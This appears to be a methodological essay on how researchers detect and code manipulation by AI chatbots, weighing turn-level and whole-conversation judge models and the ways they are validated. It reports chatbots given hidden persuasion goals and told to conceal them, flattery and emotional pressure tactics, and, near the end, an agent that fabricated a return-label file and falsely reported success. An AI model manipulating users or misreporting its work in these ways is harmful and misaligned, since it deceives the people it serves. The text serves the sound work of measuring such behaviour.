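The other reply is that manipulators act against the person's interests. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, an experiment with 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. They are concerned with AI systems that exploit people's biases and emotional vulnerabilities to steer them towards harmful outcomes. Under this test the good doctor isn't a manipulator, but neither is a doctor who exaggerates a danger to frighten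 a patient into a treatment they need. If manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning, that second doctor is manipulating the patient for their own good. The test also requires a coder to decide what is good for a stranger from one chat.

Research on protective software has a related problem. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, built 1,000 five-turn dialogues in which half the users wanted help manipulating someone and the other half were potential victims seeking advice. The software had to refuse the first group and support the second, even though the subject matter was similar. In the main test, it received each user's role in advance, but someone coding real transcripts would have to infer the role.

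It helps to check whether a person's disclosure changes the recommendation or only the pitch. If a patient is afraid of general anaesthetic, a good doctor may suggest an operation under local anaesthetic. A salesperson with one product to sell will recommend it whatever the customer fears, and will only adjust the pitch. Researchers can test a chatbot for this by giving it ten different worries. If it recommends the same three-year savings account every time and presents it as the solution to each worry, it is probably using the worries only to sell.

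Giving everyone the same advice but tailoring the reasons isn't conclusive evidence of manipulation either. Doctors advise practically every smoker to quit, and may mention grandchildren to one and running to another. They give the same advice because quitting is good for nearly all smokers, so a coder still has to ask whether the advice serves the person's interests. The transcript can show that a persuader probed for a worry and used it, but the coder often needs the system prompt, repeated runs or some knowledge of the product to call it manipulation.

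### Influence spread over many conversations

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and Brown (2024) argue that generative AI poses new persuasion risks partly because it can interact with people over long periods. Such influence may extend beyond any one conversation. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, each participant chatted with each partner in a single WhatsApp thread for a week. A coder who split a thread by day could find six friendly conversations without the final request and a seventh in which a familiar contact recommends an app.

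Real scams are harder to reconstruct. Scammers encourage promising targets to move from social media to encrypted apps. Once a victim trusts them, junior workers pass the conversation to senior staff, who try to get the money. The rapport and the request may therefore be on different platforms and come from different writers. For coding purposes, everyone writing on behalf of the operation counts as one persuader.

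Chatbots can also carry information from one conversation to the next. Researchers led by Abhisek Dash examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 65 users. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), the system had created 96% of them without the user asking, and 52% contained detailed psychological information. Some memories were guesses, as when one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana, which the user hadn't said. OpenAI has since changed how the memory works, so the percentages may be out of date. If a chatbot based an appeal on such a guess, a coder could search every transcript without finding the disclosure, so they would need the stored memories as well.

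Influence that lasts for weeks can still be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

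| Form of persuasion | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open conversation was about persuasion from the start. This difference may explain much of the gap, but it also reflects ordinary use, since a chatbot can't force people to debate economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracies.

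The result is weaker evidence about romance-baiting, where the persuader spends weeks preparing for a particular request and people may agree out of friendship to something no argument would convince them to do. The effects of a single conversation can also last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the attitude change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Together, these results give a coder no reason to assume that a tactic spread over twenty conversations is more powerful than one confined to a single chat.

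The covert arguments would also be very hard to find one chat at a time, because a chatbot mentioning a drawback of an economic policy isn't suspicious. A coder with all of one user's chats might notice that the chatbot always takes the opposite side from the user. A coder with chats from many users could see it argue for the policy with people who oppose it and against it with people who support it.

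## Coding one turn at a time

To code a chat turn by turn, researchers split the transcript into messages and have a judge model label each of the persuader's turns. They decide how much of the surrounding chat to give the judge, and whether to have it look for one cue at a time or the whole list at once. They then compare a sample of its labels with human labels and count the flagged turns. They usually report a turn rate, the number of flagged persuader turns divided by all persuader turns.

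### Google DeepMind's turn rates

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. They coded only the policy chats, because they had validated their judge only on that subject. In these chats, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for or against a policy. Its system prompt either told it to use manipulative cues or gave it only this covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The judge checked every response for the eight cues. The researchers also generated chats in which a language model played the participant.

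| Chatbot's instructions | Flagged responses, real participants | Flagged responses, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a covert goal with manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | No such group | 1.9% |

The rates are more than twice as high with simulated participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. They also say they could prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no person would read its messages, which may explain part of the gap. But the ratio between the top two rows is roughly three to one in both columns. Simulated chats therefore look more useful for comparing instructions than for estimating what real users encounter.

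Each of the eight cues has to fit in a single response, so none covers a sequence of moves across turns. Even gaslighting, which often builds up over time, counts only if the judge finds it in one message. The chatbot could have built rapport before making an appeal, or probed for a worry and used it later, without the sequence raising either rate. Foot-in-the-door was less likely in these chats because the experimenters asked for a signature and a donation themselves, after the chat had ended.

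The turn rate was also a poor guide to influence. It more than tripled when the chatbot was explicitly told to manipulate, yet the two groups of policy participants didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated. Chats with othering or doubt about the environment tended to have more belief change, and chats with appeals to fear or guilt tended to have less. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

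### Checking the judge against people

Akbulut and colleagues built a validation set of 499 responses from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, plus others from experts and their own team. On clear examples, which two to five outside experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. The researchers also assembled hard cases, mostly responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and left out obvious negatives. On these cases, the judge matched human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people rejected about 30% of its flags.

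Neither figure gives the judge's accuracy on the real chats, because those chats contain easy and hard responses in unknown proportions. To estimate that accuracy, researchers would need people to label a random sample of the responses used to calculate the published rate.

Experts then reviewed a small number of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and -0.046, slightly worse than chance, between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable, if conservative, concept of the cues than laypeople have. That may be right, but 0.15 is very weak agreement and could equally mean that the definitions don't settle borderline cases for anyone.

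Judges also did better on clear cases in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where five people labelled each turn. A judge giving yes-or-no answers scored 0.93 on the roughly one quarter of items where all five agreed, and 0.755 where the winning label had only two votes. Validating a judge only on clear examples can therefore make it look more accurate than it is on harder ones.

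How people check the labels also matters. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label persuasion strategies in debates between people and a language model. An author who reviewed the labels put their accuracy at 73.3%, compared with 90.2% for the simpler question of whether a turn showed a change of stance. The reviewers could see the model's answers, which probably made them more inclined to agree. Comparing the model's labels with ones people assign from scratch is a harder test.

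### One cue at a time or all eight

For 12,000 responses, asking the judge about all eight cues together takes 12,000 calls, and asking about each one separately takes 96,000. But separate questions let researchers redefine one cue and rerun only that part. Either way, false alarms for the eight cues add up when researchers count responses with *at least one* cue. If a judge wrongly reports each cue in 1% of responses that contain none, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 7.7% of those responses. That is close to the 8.8% that Akbulut and colleagues found for a chatbot with only a covert goal.

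Their judge evidently did better than that on easy material, since it flagged 1.9% of responses from chatbots told to help. But a judge has more chances to make mistakes when a chatbot argues hard for one side than when it is neutral, so we can't tell from the 1.9% how many of the other flags were wrong.

Overlapping labels are another source of error. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a classifier that scored about 0.6 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78 when the researchers removed the label "why", which is easy to confuse with another label, "question". Two of the eight manipulation cues, appeal to fear and false urgency, could overlap in the same way, as in "Your savings will be worthless by Friday." If the judge confuses the two, the response still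 counts as flagged, so the overall rate should be more reliable than the rate for any one cue.

Researchers can also save time by sending many turns in one call. Garces, Fernandez-Nieto and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation*, using a small DeepSeek model to code 4,057 utterances by nursing students in a simulated emergency. F1 was between 0.60 and 0.63 with one utterance per call, and between 0.19 and 0.39 with 70. Batches of 20 lowered F1 only slightly when the prompt included explicit decision rules, and were roughly nine to twenty times faster.

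Batching also changes the context unit, because a judge that receives ten consecutive turns at once can read the last nine when it labels the first. Basing labels only on earlier turns therefore requires labeling each turn of a chat in a separate call.

### Labelling attempts to persuade

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) replaced the list of cues with a single question. They instructed a model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitements to violence, usually over three rounds. After each persuader turn, a judge read the conversation so far and decided whether the newest message contained an attempt to persuade the user of the statement. The judge's prompt included the statement and the persuader's goal.

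In this design, the coding unit is one turn, and the context unit is that turn plus everything before it. Akbulut and colleagues don't print their judge's prompt or report how much of the chat it was given, so their rates could come from a judge that was given isolated responses or one that was given whole transcripts.

Attempted persuasion is a much broader category than manipulation because it includes sound arguments for true statements. Every model that Kowal and colleagues compared attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics. In the invented savings chats, both the assistant's advice to lock away the emergency fund and the adviser's advice to keep it within reach would count as attempts to persuade.

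People seem to find this question easier to agree on. The judge matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. The sample deliberately included many of the rare messages without an attempt and left out outright refusals, which are easy to label and would have inflated the agreement.

The judge was less accurate on finer scales. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade with a given intensity and had the judge guess which intensity they had set. Its accuracy was 86% when the choice was yes or no, 58% on a three-point scale and 2% on a 100-point scale, where it kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85. The persuader may have caused some of these errors, since it's unclear whether any model can argue at exactly 62% strength. The results are still a good reason to ask a judge for yes-or-no labels.

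The measured rate of attempts also depended on the judge. When five judge models labelled the same first-round messages from GPT-4o on the most harmful topics, the rate ranged from 56% to 65%. With a different model playing the user, it ranged from 57% to 74%. A gap of 17 percentage points could reverse the order of two similar systems if researchers used a different judge for each.

Attempts became less common over ten rounds, as the chats drifted off topic or the persuader began to flatter the user. A ten-round test may therefore produce a lower turn rate than a three-round test of the same model.

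FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the measure, later applied it to newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

### How much of the chat the judge reads

The savings-app chat shows what each choice of context adds.

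| Judge reads | Turn 3, "What's the worst worry on your mind?" | Turn 8, "Now lock away your whole emergency fund for three years, for your family." |
|---|---|---|
| Only that turn | An ordinary question | A possible appeal to guilt |
| Also the three messages before it | A question that follows talk of bad sleep | A heavier request, just after the user agreed to 500 dollars |
| Everything before it | The same | An appeal that uses the user's fear of letting the family down |
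| The whole chat | A question whose answer the assistant later exploits | The same |

The user mentions this fear nine messages before turn 8, so a judge that receives only the last three or even eight messages can't connect the two.

Experiments on how context affects coding have mostly used labels other than manipulation. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked people to rate replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations after reading none, some or all of the earlier dialogue. Agreement on whether a reply was relevant had a kappa of 0.53 with no context, 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Raters with no context also gave higher ratings, apparently because they had no evidence against the reply. A coder looking for manipulation without context might be too lenient with a persuader for the same reason.

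More context didn't always make raters agree more. When Siro and colleagues asked raters how useful a reply was, agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with some context but fell to 0.56 with the full dialogue. These raters also saw the user's next message, which sometimes made the judgment harder, for example when the user suddenly expressed interest in a different film.

Studies of abusive comments found that context can move labels in either direction:

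- *Toxicity Detection* (2020) reports that showing people the previous comment and the discussion title changed 5.2% of labels in one dataset. Most of these changes were from non-toxic to toxic, according to *Graphically Speaking* (2025).
- *Graphically Speaking* also describes a 2021 study of 8,000 tweets in which the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when people could read the thread.
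- Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, had people label 6,846 Reddit comments with and without the preceding comment. Of those labelled hateful with it, only 57.4% were labelled hateful without it.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the comment "A brick is more effective" looks harmless until the reader learns that it answers someone who wants to hit a woman with a chair. Their figures imply that about 38% of all labels differed between the two versions. But different people labelled each version, so some of the differences are ordinary disagreement. The researchers also searched for comments near hate words, which probably gave them more ambiguous cases than a random sample would.

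Recent studies of automated coders found smaller gains from context. Garces and colleagues told their model to consider the three preceding utterances, and F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.61 when the model coded one utterance per call. They also added a rule about confidence to that prompt, so even this difference may not come from the context. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), earlier utterances raised the average F1 for persuasion strategies from about 56–58 out of 100 to 61 in the best case, which also used video. For *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), researchers gave a model everything before each student message. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, at a kappa of 0.58 for broad labels, but the researchers don't report a version without context.

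These averages may hide large differences between labels. The nursing model scored at least 0.80 on recognising questions, which usually requires only the sentence itself. It scored about 0.2 on "handover", a briefing for team members who have just arrived, and adding the three preceding utterances didn't improve this. To recognise a handover, a coder needs to know who has just entered the room, and that information may be much further back. Similarly, context should matter little for a blatant threat with a deadline but a great deal for an appeal built on something the user said earlier. The simplest test is to run the judge on the same chats with different amounts of context and report the rate for each cue.

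### Why set-up turns look innocent

Some set-up turns can't be identified from earlier context alone. Suppose two assistants have identical chats up to and including the request to move 20 dollars. One then stops, while the other goes on to ask for 500 and eventually the emergency fund. Only the second has used foot-in-the-door, but a judge that reads only as far as the 20-dollar request sees the same text in both cases and has no basis for labelling them differently. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the evidence appears only in later turns.

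Kowal and colleagues tell the judge the persuader's goal, which gives it a reason to flag messages that might serve that goal. A judge told that the savings app is meant to sell a locked account might flag the questions about sleep and worries as preparation for the sale. But it might also flag every friendly message from that app, including those in chats that never lead to a request.

The judge can recognise the set-up if it reads the whole chat, but this changes what the turn rate means. Suppose a strict judge that reads each turn in isolation flags only the assistant's last turn, giving a rate of one in eight. A judge that reads the whole chat might also flag the question about worries and the requests for 20 and 500 dollars, giving a rate of four in eight for the same behavior. Researchers can avoid some of this discrepancy by giving early turns neutral labels, such as "asks about a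 worry" or "makes a small request", and deciding later whether they belong to a tactic.

### Where turn coding works well

Turn labels show where a cue occurs. If a judge flags turn 8 for guilt, a person can read that message next to the definition and accept or reject the label, often in seconds. To check a disputed label on a whole 40-turn conversation, they would have to read all 40 turns and guess which ones led to the label. With turn labels, researchers can also see what the user said just before the cue and how they responded to it.

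A turn coder that reads only the current and earlier messages can work while a chat is still running. In the savings app, it could flag the final request before the user saw it, and the app could hold it back. A judge that needs the complete transcript could flag the same request only after the user had agreed.

Running a judge after every turn can take a lot of compute, especially if it rereads the whole chat each time. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used less compute by training small classifiers on a language model's internal activity and applying them turn by turn. In one conversation about giving to charity, the classifier's estimate that the listener had been persuaded dropped sharply when the listener refused, then wrongly rose again when the two exchanged a friendly "Have a nice day!" A live system that acted on each new score would have treated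 the listener as persuaded after that goodbye.

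## Coding the whole conversation at once

To code a whole conversation, researchers give a judge model the finished transcript and a list of tactics with definitions, then ask it for a yes-or-no label or a score for each tactic. They should also have it quote the messages behind each label so that a person can check them. This method takes one call per conversation, so coding the DeepMind policy chats this way would have taken about 2,400 calls instead of at least 12,000. However, judges can become less accurate as transcripts get longer.

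The judge's answer can depend on how the question is worded. If an assistant gives sound advice in 39 turns and invents a deadline in one, the judge should answer yes to "Does this conversation contain any manipulation?" but might answer no to "Was the assistant manipulative overall?" Neither question covers whether several turns work together as one tactic, although detecting such tactics is the main reason to give the judge the whole transcript.

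### How CogManip scores a dialogue

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios about purchases, life plans, emotional troubles, public controversies and unclear rules. Each model received a hidden objective, a description of the user's weaknesses and an order never to mention the objective. It wrote four replies per dialogue and, before each one, an analysis of its strategy that the user couldn't see. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and judged all 13,000 dialogues.

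The judge scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10, including fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail. Its prompt set out three steps:

1. Go through the dialogue turn by turn and list every strategy used in each turn.
2. Quote the sentences that support each strategy.
3. Score each strategy for the dialogue as a whole.

The judge had to give every strategy on the turn-by-turn list a score above zero, so a strategy it noticed in one turn out of four counted as present in the conversation. This applies an any-turn rule, which counts a conversation as manipulative if at least one of its turns is flagged, to each of 15 strategies separately. The rule determines which strategies are present but not how strong they are, because the judge could still choose a score from 1 to 10. Under such a rule, each extra turn gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm.

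The prompt also set a very low threshold. It told the judge to find as many strategies as possible in each turn and "Do not give 0 lightly". Even one extra sympathetic sentence had to score between 1 and 3 if the model had planned it as a tactic. In three of the five scenario categories, the judge found more than five strategies per dialogue on average. Still, it found no dialogue in which the model denied facts the user had stated or refused to back down after the user pointed out an error, which were two of the strategies.

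Yue and colleagues add the 15 scores into a total out of 150, which reflects both how many strategies appear and how strong they are. Five faint strategies scored 2 each give the same total as one extreme case of emotional blackmail scored 10.

A few of the definitions cover several turns. One form of obfuscation is failing to give a clear answer in two or more consecutive turns, and "feint and bait" often involves softening the tone, building trust and then pushing the hidden objective. The prompt includes a warning to the judge that a strategy may begin in one round and finish in another. But the required output lists strategies under individual rounds and has no field for linking them, so a reader can't tell whether the judge found a sequence or several separate moves.

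### What the judge learned from private reasoning

Three strategies had average scores above 3: excessive flattery or sympathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and feigning neutrality. All three definitions refer to the model's private reasoning. Every model also had a hidden objective and an order to conceal it, so a model that merely followed its instructions came close to meeting the last two definitions. Researchers who have only the chat can't apply these definitions as written, and shouldn't compare their rates with CogManip's.

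A follow-up experiment suggests that the judge sometimes mistook real neutrality for a pretence. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete, to respect the user's autonomy and to avoid covert guidance. Its average score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points and its score for creating dependency by 1.41, but its scores for feigned neutrality and for pretending to share the user's goals rose. Yue and colleagues think these increases may reflect more cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation.

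The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the scores, because the same judge applied the same low threshold to every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, and each differed significantly from each of the other nine models. Long replies alone don't explain their high scores, since GPT-5.4 wrote by far the longest replies and wasn't in the top group.

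Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the dialogues. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.459, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence of consistency and cite a very small p-value, but with so many dialogues, that shows only that the correlation isn't zero. Before the adjustment, some people's totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's fell mostly between 20 and 40, so a total of 30 means little on its own.

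### A staged pattern over four turns

Yue and colleagues also looked at when each strategy appeared. In early turns, models more often blurred definitions, agreed with the user's mistakes or blamed problems on the user's sensitivity. Invented facts, false authority and fake concessions were concentrated in the middle. Dependency and emotional blackmail came mainly towards the end. Yue and colleagues describe this as a progression from controlling definitions, through shaping the facts, to emotional pressure.

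Researchers interested in stages therefore need turn labels, even if they report only conversation scores.

With only four turns, it's hard to say what "late" means. In a 40-turn chat, emotional pressure might arrive at turn 4 or turn 40. The pattern is also an average over many dialogues, so it could arise if some models blurred definitions early and others applied emotional pressure late, with few dialogues containing the full progression.

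The simulated user may also have contributed to this progression. Its prompt gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses, and it always stayed for all four rounds, while real people might leave after the second. The judge had been told that strategies can start early and finish later, which may have led it to see a progression. Researchers could check this by labelling each turn with only the earlier messages visible and seeing whether the same order appears.

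### How well people agree on a whole dialogue

Older datasets label complete dialogues. For MentalManip, a 2024 collection of film dialogues, Wang and colleagues asked annotators whether each dialogue "contained elements" of manipulation, so a single line could justify a yes. The dialogues averaged only 6.5 utterances, and annotators could highlight the parts they found manipulative. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) applies the same definition to 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which have the hesitations and interruptions that film scripts usually lack.

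For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 write both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user. They told the model to make the chatbot use a particular manipulation tactic, be persuasive or simply be helpful. People then rated each finished conversation for manipulation in general and for seven tactics. The raters found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations written to include a tactic, 75% of those written to be persuasive and 10% of those written to be helpful.

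Several people in a courtroom may be trying to influence one another, so coders also have to identify who is being manipulative. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) labels 1,063 courtroom conversations, some from television court shows, for whether anyone was manipulative, who the main manipulator was and which techniques that person used.

| Dataset | Agreement that a dialogue is manipulative | Agreement on the tactic |
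|---|---|---|
| MentalManip, Wang and colleagues | 0.596 (Fleiss' kappa) | Not comparable |
| ChatbotManip, Contro and colleagues | 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.17 to 0.59 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| LegalCon, Sheshanarayana and colleagues | 0.68 (Cohen's kappa) | 0.41 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

These statistics aren't strictly comparable, but people evidently find it easier to agree that something is wrong with a conversation than to agree on which tactic was used. In the courtroom dialogues, agreement on the main manipulator was in between, at 0.59.

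Contro and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most items fall into one category, as they did here. It was 0.80 for manipulation in general and 0.56 across all the labels. The same general label can look moderately or highly reliable depending on the statistic, so a study of mostly manipulative conversations should report both statistics.

Judge models also had difficulty identifying specific tactics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 for manipulation in general but only 0.46 to 0.64 for individual tactics. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always answered yes would have scored at least 0.80 on this set.

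Reciprocity pressure, one of the seven tactics, is by definition a sequence in which the chatbot does the user a small favour and then makes a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 44% of the conversations in which people had seen it, its lowest rate for any tactic. It found 91% of the conversations in which the chatbot had intensified a fear, which can happen in a single message. A judge can evidently read the whole transcript without connecting its parts, but one difficult label isn't enough to establish a general weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model.

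### Real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, coded whole conversations on a much larger scale. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of ordinary Claude use in December 2025. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

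The three main scales measured the potential for a user to lose autonomy:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

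These figures are not rates of manipulation, because a study that measures loss of autonomy can miss manipulation and can also count cases where nobody manipulated anyone. A conversation in which a user asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner could be rated severe for action distortion potential, although Claude isn't steering the user towards any goal. Reality distortion most often came from excessive agreement with what users already believed, and rarely from outright fabrication. The savings-app assistant, by contrast, might score low on all three scales, since it states no obvious falsehood and the user never asks it to take over a decision.

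The rating rules also differ from CogManip's. For reality distortion, the judge considers how often the problem occurs, how much is at stake and how confidently the AI speaks. One instance every five to ten messages indicates a clear problem, while one in 20 or more usually doesn't count as a pattern. A single confident claim about a medical diagnosis can still be rated moderate. A single instance in a long chat about films might therefore not count, whereas under CogManip's rule one listed turn always gives a score above zero. Even if both studies reported a "share of conversations", they would be measuring different things.

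The rating is lower when the user pushes back. That makes sense in a study of autonomy, because a user who questions the AI is still exercising judgment. But, as with foot-in-the-door, a label that depends on the user's replies works poorly for comparing how persuaders behave.

Reading whole conversations revealed escalation that isolated turns would hide, since "You're right" looks harmless in any one reply. In most groups of similar conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, users took each confirmation as support for a more elaborate belief. This evidence comes from model-written summaries of those groups, though, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that such summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

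To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, the three above and four for risk factors such as vulnerability. The judge chose exactly the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would fail it only in severe cases. 50 conversations are also far too few to confirm a rate of 0.076%. If the judge wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of conversations that the full procedure would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, which would lower the measured rate. Sharma and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be read as precise estimates.

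### One vivid turn can colour every score

When people rate someone on several qualities, a strong impression of one quality tends to influence their ratings of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge model that scores 15 strategies in one answer may show the same effect. For example, a serious threat in turn 6 might raise its scores for flattery and false authority.

Two studies offer some indirect evidence of this. Wang and colleagues found that GPT models tended to mistake dialogues with profanity for manipulation, and GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 non-manipulative film dialogues. That model is long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current judges. Contro and colleagues trained a small classifier that, more often than human annotators, found either no tactics in a conversation or nearly all of them. This suggests that it was mostly making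 one general judgment and copying it across the labels.

Scores can also correlate because the tactics occur together. A message that makes someone doubt their judgment may well make them feel bad about themselves too. Researchers therefore can't identify a halo effect from correlated scores alone.

The most direct remedy is to ask the judge about each tactic in a separate call, but for CogManip's 13,000 dialogues and 15 strategies this would take 195,000 calls. A check that needs fewer calls is to replace the most striking turn in each of a sample of conversations with something neutral and run the judge again. If the savings-app assistant's last turn becomes "Good luck with your savings", the foot-in-the-door label should stay the same, because it rests on the requests for 20 and 500 dollars.

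### Knowing that the person gave in

Suppose two users receive the same eight turns from the savings-app assistant and give the same replies until the end, when one agrees to lock away the emergency fund and the other refuses. The assistant behaved the same way in both conversations, so it should get the same scores. But a judge that reads the first user's agreement may score the earlier turns higher for pressure. This is a form of hindsight bias, in which an outcome seems more predictable once it is known.

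CogManip is open to this error because its judge rated the user's resistance and the assistant's manipulation in the same answer. When Yue and colleagues averaged the results for each model in each scenario category, the two ratings had a correlation of about −0.89. They conclude that stronger manipulation had a greater effect on the user. That may be true, but the judge could also have inferred manipulation because the user gave in. The correlation is even harder to interpret because the simulated user was instructed to waver when the assistant targeted its weaknesses.

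Researchers can hide the outcome by removing the persuadee's final decision and anything after it that reveals the decision, such as a thank-you or an order confirmation. They should also remove any summary at the end, because it can give the judge much of the answer. Contro and colleagues, for example, instructed the model writing each conversation to finish with a line stating the user's choice and a score for how well the conversation illustrated the tactic.

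The judge needs the user's earlier replies and the persuader's later turns to identify tactics such as foot-in-the-door. A pitch that exploits an earlier disclosure is evidence of the tactic, but the user's final agreement is evidence only of its effect, which a separate call can rate afterwards. To measure how much the outcome still biases the judge, researchers can change the final yes to a no in the same conversations and compare the persuader's scores.

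### Finding a plan in a coincidence

A judge with a list of tactics and a long transcript can often piece together what looks like a plan to manipulate, and could do so even with the honest adviser's chat. Even when models detect manipulation, they may blame the wrong party. Sheshanarayana and colleagues report that models frequently misattributed manipulative intent in the courtroom dialogues. Their best system correctly decided whether a dialogue was manipulative 73% of the time but correctly named the main manipulator only 61% of the time.

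One remedy is to make the judge write the strongest innocent reading first, then list whatever in the transcript conflicts with it. For the savings-app assistant, the innocent reading is that it started with 20 dollars to find out what the user could afford. The last turn conflicts with that reading, because the user wanted a cushion against losing work, and money locked away for three years can't provide one. The same exercise leads the judge to clear the adviser, who announces the steps in advance and recommends keeping the fund within reach.

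This remedy could easily make the judge miss real manipulation, because skilled manipulators supply an innocent explanation themselves and a language model can invent one for almost anything. Researchers should run the judge with and without this step on conversations they already know to be manipulative or innocent, and check that the step removes more false alarms than correct labels of manipulation.

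Another test is to edit the transcript so that the user's worst worry is a fear of illness, but leave the assistant's final appeal as "for your family". The appeal then no longer uses the disclosure, so a judge that still reports adaptive probing is inferring a connection that isn't in the transcript.

### Where in the conversation is the tactic?

The judge should give an exact quotation and a turn number for each part of the tactic, so that the conversation label is easier to check. For foot-in-the-door, these parts are the small request, the agreement and the larger request. A simple program can then confirm that each quotation appears in the stated turn, but a person still has to decide whether the quotations support the label.

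CogManip sensibly requires the judge to give quotations before scores, since a judge that scores first may then select quotations to justify its score. Sheshanarayana and colleagues use a separate model to search for evidence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype that similarly shows evidence to chatbot users. They can open each detected tactic to see its definition and the excerpts in which it appeared, and jump from an excerpt to the original reply.

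Some problems are omissions, which leave no sentence to quote. For example, Sharma and colleagues count an AI's repeated failure to challenge a false belief. In such cases, a judge can quote the user's claim and the reply that did not challenge it. Under their study's privacy rule, nobody read the raw conversations, and the published summaries contain illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. With such a rule, software could still verify that a judge's quotations appear in the conversation, but no person could check whether they justify the rating.

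## Linking turns into sequences

Turn labels miss tactics that depend on several messages, and a judge that reads a whole conversation may notice those messages without connecting them. Researchers can instead make the sequence itself the coding unit:

1. A judge model logs neutral events in each turn, such as a request and its cost, a disclosure, an expression of warmth, an agreement or a refusal.
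2. A program applies written rules to the log and saves every set of events that fits a tactic.
3. A judge or a person reads the saved turns side by side and accepts or rejects the match.
4. Researchers record where each accepted sequence starts and ends and which turns belong to it.

For example, the log entry for turn 3 of the savings chats records only that the persuader asked about a worry and what the user disclosed.

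*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure to check whether AI agents report their work honestly. The agents do everyday chores, such as returning a purchase, in simulated apps. A judge extracts the agent's claims and the results of its actions, with turn numbers, and then decides whether any claim misled the user. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own "return label" file, emailed that instead and reported success. The report looks false only when read alongside the earlier error.

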